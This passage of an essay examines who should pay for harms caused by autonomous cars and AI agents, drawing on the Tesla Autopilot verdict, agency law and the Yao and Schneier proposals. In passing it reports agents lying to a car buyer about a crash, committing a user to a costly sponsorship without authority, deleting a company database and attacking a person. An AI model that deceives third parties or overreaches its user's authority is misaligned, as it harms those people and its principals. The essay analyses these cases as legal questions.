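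In August 2025, a civil jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash, as Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

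Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. That was a third of the total loss of about $129 million, and McGee was responsible for the other two thirds. The jury then added $200 million in *punitive damages*, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. Tesla therefore owed almost six times its share of the loss.

In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) still listed the case as pending that summer. The Chamber, a business lobby, argues that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the appeals court to reverse the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation,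 according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Three times Tesla's share of the compensation would be about $128 million.

Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla should not pay any punitive damages, partly because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. That reason is weak, because whether a company deserves punishment depends on what the company did, and the driver's greater fault doesn't make Tesla's conduct any better. The relevant argument is the Foundation's other one, that Tesla did nothing reprehensible.

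Like mock jurors' percentages, the verdict compares the parties and is a poor guide to how much blame McGee deserves.

### When the agent is software

If the car seller had hired a human broker who lied about the crash, the buyer could normally recover her loss from the seller. Under American agency law, a principal is liable for false statements that an agent makes with authority to speak for the principal, even if the principal knew nothing about them. A person who sends someone else to bargain benefits from the deal, and the other party has no say in who is sent.

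An employer is generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. The exception is when an employee goes on a *frolic*, abandoning the job for their own purposes, as when a delivery driver takes the van to the beach. A client who hires an *independent contractor* and lets them decide how to do the job generally isn't liable for the contractor's carelessness. For example, if a plumber floods the flat below, the neighbour would usually claim from the plumber.

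These rules all assume that the agent is someone with legal duties. An employer is liable for an employee's wrong, but software has no legal duties, so it commits no wrong for which its user could be liable. The contractor rule also works partly because the victim can sue the contractor. If courts excused the car seller by treating the software as a contractor, the buyer would have to find someone else to sue, such as the developer.

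Courts can avoid the problem by treating the software's statements as its user's own. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes how Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline later refused to honour. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but lost because the airline was as responsible for its chatbot's statements as for its website. The same approach would let the buyer treat "this car has never been in a crash" as the seller's statement. It would not show that the seller knew the statement was false, which matters if the buyer alleges fraud.

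Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI cannot argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This applies to users such as the car seller. But Yao (2026) points out in *Acting with AI* that the law does not settle how to divide responsibility between a user and a developer. The buyer must still establish a legal claim against the seller, and the seller may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable. AB 316 does not weaken the rider's best defence, which is that they did nothing careless.

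An agent may also spend its user's money in ways the user didn't want. Regulation E, a federal rule, limits what American bank customers lose through unauthorised electronic transfers. A transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it a card or other means of access, unless the customer had told the bank that this person no longer had permission. The rule makes sense when a customer lends a card to a nephew who overspends. It is unclear whether software counts as a "person" under the rule, but a bank that thinks it does could leave the customer with the loss. Schneier asks whether Visa, which is working with OpenAI on agents that shop for people, will take responsibility for unwanted purchases, and why anyone would trust the system if it won't.

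Contracts can shift some of these losses. A developer's terms might make users responsible for everything their agents do, and a court might enforce this against the car seller. The buyer never agreed to those terms, so they don't affect any claim she has against the developer.

### Two ways to pay without fault

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin ask whether users of fully autonomous cars should pay for accidents they had no duty, and perhaps no way, to prevent. They consider two schemes. In one, all users share the cost of all accidents through a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps according to how far they drive. In the other, whoever was using the car that crashed is personally responsible.

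They accept the shared scheme because using a car puts other people at risk, even when it isn't wrong. Every user takes much the same risk, so each should carry a similar part of the burden. If a million people use autonomous cars, which cause ten accidents a year costing $500,000 each, everyone pays $5 a year under the shared scheme. Under the other, ten people owe $500,000 each and the rest owe nothing, although all of them did the same thing.

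Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reject making the unlucky user pay because they think it relies on moral luck. The philosopher Thomas Nagel held that luck affects how much a person is to blame only if they did something wrong. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin object that even a careful driver knowingly takes a small risk with other people's lives, which might be slightly blameworthy, especially if the trip was unnecessary. If so, Nagel's distinction between faultless and faulty drivers disappears. The two writers find it absurd that luck should make no difference to how much we blame a perfectly innocent driver but a great difference if the driver is very slightly at fault.

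A defender of moral luck could answer that the effect of luck grows gradually with the fault, and so hardly matters for a nearly faultless driver. The argument also concerns blame more than payment. Someone could reject moral luck and still think that Jerry, who took a risk that turned out badly, should cover the loss himself. The better objection to making him pay alone is that this would ruin a few people for a choice that millions make, when a small charge on everyone would compensate the victims just as well.

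Compulsory insurance brings existing law close to the shared scheme. *Reasonable, Adequate and Efficient Allocation of Liability Costs for Automated Vehicles* describes how German law combines strict liability for the keeper with insurance that the owner must buy. Most of the cost therefore falls on everyone who pays premiums rather than on the unlucky keeper, though a keeper whose premium rises after an accident still bears a little of it alone.

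Sharing the cost would work less well for software agents. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin limit their scheme to cars that users have maintained, updated and not tampered with, so that the risks are comparable. The risks from agents vary much more because they depend on each user's instructions. Suppose careless users give bare instructions and their agents wrongly cancel a stranger's order in one job out of 50, while careful users' agents do so in one out of 200. If each mistake costs the stranger $1,500, the expected cost per job is $30 for careless users and $7.50 for careful ones. With equal numbers of each, a flat charge of $18.75 per job would make careful users pay $11.25 towards careless users' mistakes. An insurer could charge the two groups different rates, but it would need to know how people instruct their agents.

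A common fund should not cover the loss from the lie about the crash. The seller received the $1,500 that the buyer lost, so if other users compensated the buyer, the seller would profit from the deception at their expense. A fund makes more sense for losses that bring the user no gain, such as the deletion of PocketOS's database or the attack on Scott Shambaugh, and especially when the victim can't find out who the user is, as in Shambaugh's case.

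The main reason for protecting manufacturers doesn't apply to such agents either. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would limit carmakers' liability, except for knowingly selling dangerous cars, because safer cars could save many lives and very heavy liability might stop companies from developing them. An agent that gets a better price for a used car doesn't save lives. If its developer can't afford to compensate the people it deceives, the developer has a reason to fix the agent before selling it.

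### Should the user or the developer pay?

Yao would decide such cases by looking at how the user and the agent divided the planning. A court would first use the log to find the step that caused the harm. It would then ask whether a human had set a goal, whether the step was a means to that goal, whether the agent had permission to take the step, and whether it should have asked first because the step was risky, for instance because it affected a third party.

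When an agent pursues the user's goal by means the user never chose, Yao treats it like an independent contractor. Liability should then fall on the developer, or on whoever deployed the agent without adequate limits, and not automatically on the user. When the agent replaces the user's goal with one of its own, Yao compares this to a frolic and would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective product. Developers could protect themselves by building agents that ask before taking high-risk steps, show how uncertain they are, check that they are still doing what the user wants, and keep reliable logs. A court could hold a missing log against the company that should have kept it.

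Schneier takes a simpler approach, writing that AI agents are "agents of the person or organization that deploys them" and that the law should treat them as such. A company that would be liable for a human writer's mistakes should be liable for an AI's, since otherwise it could escape liability by replacing the writer. He supports this with a German ruling from June 2026 that made Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. The court rejected Google's defence that users can check the summaries. By the same reasoning, a car seller should not be able to use the defence that the buyer could have had the car inspected.

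The two proposals can lead to different results, for example when an agent makes an expensive promise. Yao describes Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. The organisers threatened to bar him when he said he couldn't pay, and he eventually paid almost €4,000 to attend.

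| Harm | Schneier's principle | Yao's framework |
|---|---|---|
| The lie about the car's history | The seller pays, if the seller counts as deploying the agent | Mainly the developer, if the agent could make such claims without asking |
| The Davos sponsorship | Heyneman is bound, as a company is by contracts its agent signs | Heyneman is at fault only if he knowingly gave the agent power to make such commitments |
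| The attack on Scott Shambaugh | The operator pays | The operator, depending on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent, and possibly the developer |

Yao's answer is more convincing in the Davos case. Asking for help getting a speaking slot does not mean agreeing to spend $31,000, and the organisers could have asked Heyneman to confirm. Ordinary agency law might also protect him, because it does not usually bind a principal to a deal the agent had neither actual nor apparent authority to make.

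Yao's comparison with a contractor seems wrong for the car sale. The contractor rule is for harms like the flooded flat, whereas a lie that helps close a sale is part of the deal itself, and the seller keeps the money. The comparison also rewards vague instructions, because a seller who tells an agent only to get the best price controls its methods less than one who writes careful rules, and so would be further from liability. In the die-roll experiments, people cheated most when they could set a goal without spelling out the cheating, so the law should be wary of making that the safest way to instruct an agent. Yao partly addresses this by letting courts find users negligent when they knowingly give an agent too much freedom. That would probably apply to MJ Rathbun's operator, who told the agent to stop asking questions, but perhaps not to a first-time seller.

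Schneier's principle also has difficulties when applied to consumers. Almost all his examples are businesses, which can test an AI, insure against its mistakes and include the cost in their prices. A private seller can do little of this. It is also unclear who "deploys" a consumer's agent. The seller gave it a job, but a company runs it, and Schneier's question about Visa suggests he expects the company to bear some of the cost.

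Combining seller and developer liability would serve the buyer best. She should be able to recover her $1,500 from the seller, whom she can find and who has the money. The developer should cover any further losses the seller suffers because the agent was defective, such as legal fees, unless the seller's own carelessness caused them. The buyer would then not have to work out from a log she has never seen whether the instruction or the model was at fault.

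### Where law and blame should part

The law can fairly require payment for a harm without blaming anyone for it. An insurer that compensates the injured pedestrian does not accuse the rider or anyone else of wrongdoing, and neither does the car seller who repays the $1,500. The law should avoid making either payment look like an admission of fault, because users who fear looking guilty may delay paying or hide what happened.

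Punishment should stay much closer to blame, since to convict someone is to state publicly that they did wrong. The British immunity for users-in-charge is consistent with this, because it protects people from conviction for how a machine drove when they were legally allowed not to watch it. But under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, defendants who rely on the immunity must prove that they were a user-in-charge at the time. The evidence will often be in the car's data, so this burden is fair only if the company that holds the data has to hand it over.

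If a supervising driver was required to watch, a court should be more lenient when the driver's mind wandered than when the driver chose to do something else, because a wandering mind is morally less blameworthy. The cyclist should get compensation either way.

People can also deserve blame for things that are legal. In most American states, a rider who saw the pedestrian lying on the pavement and walked away would break no law, although failing to help can be a crime in Germany. Most people would think badly of that rider even if the company's insurer paid every medical bill.

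Victims can struggle to get an explanation through a lawsuit, because each side has a reason to admit as little as possible. The 2024 Act provides for inspectors to identify the causes of accidents involving automated vehicles, and expressly not to establish blame or liability. They could tell an injured pedestrian why the taxi swerved, which the rider did not know.
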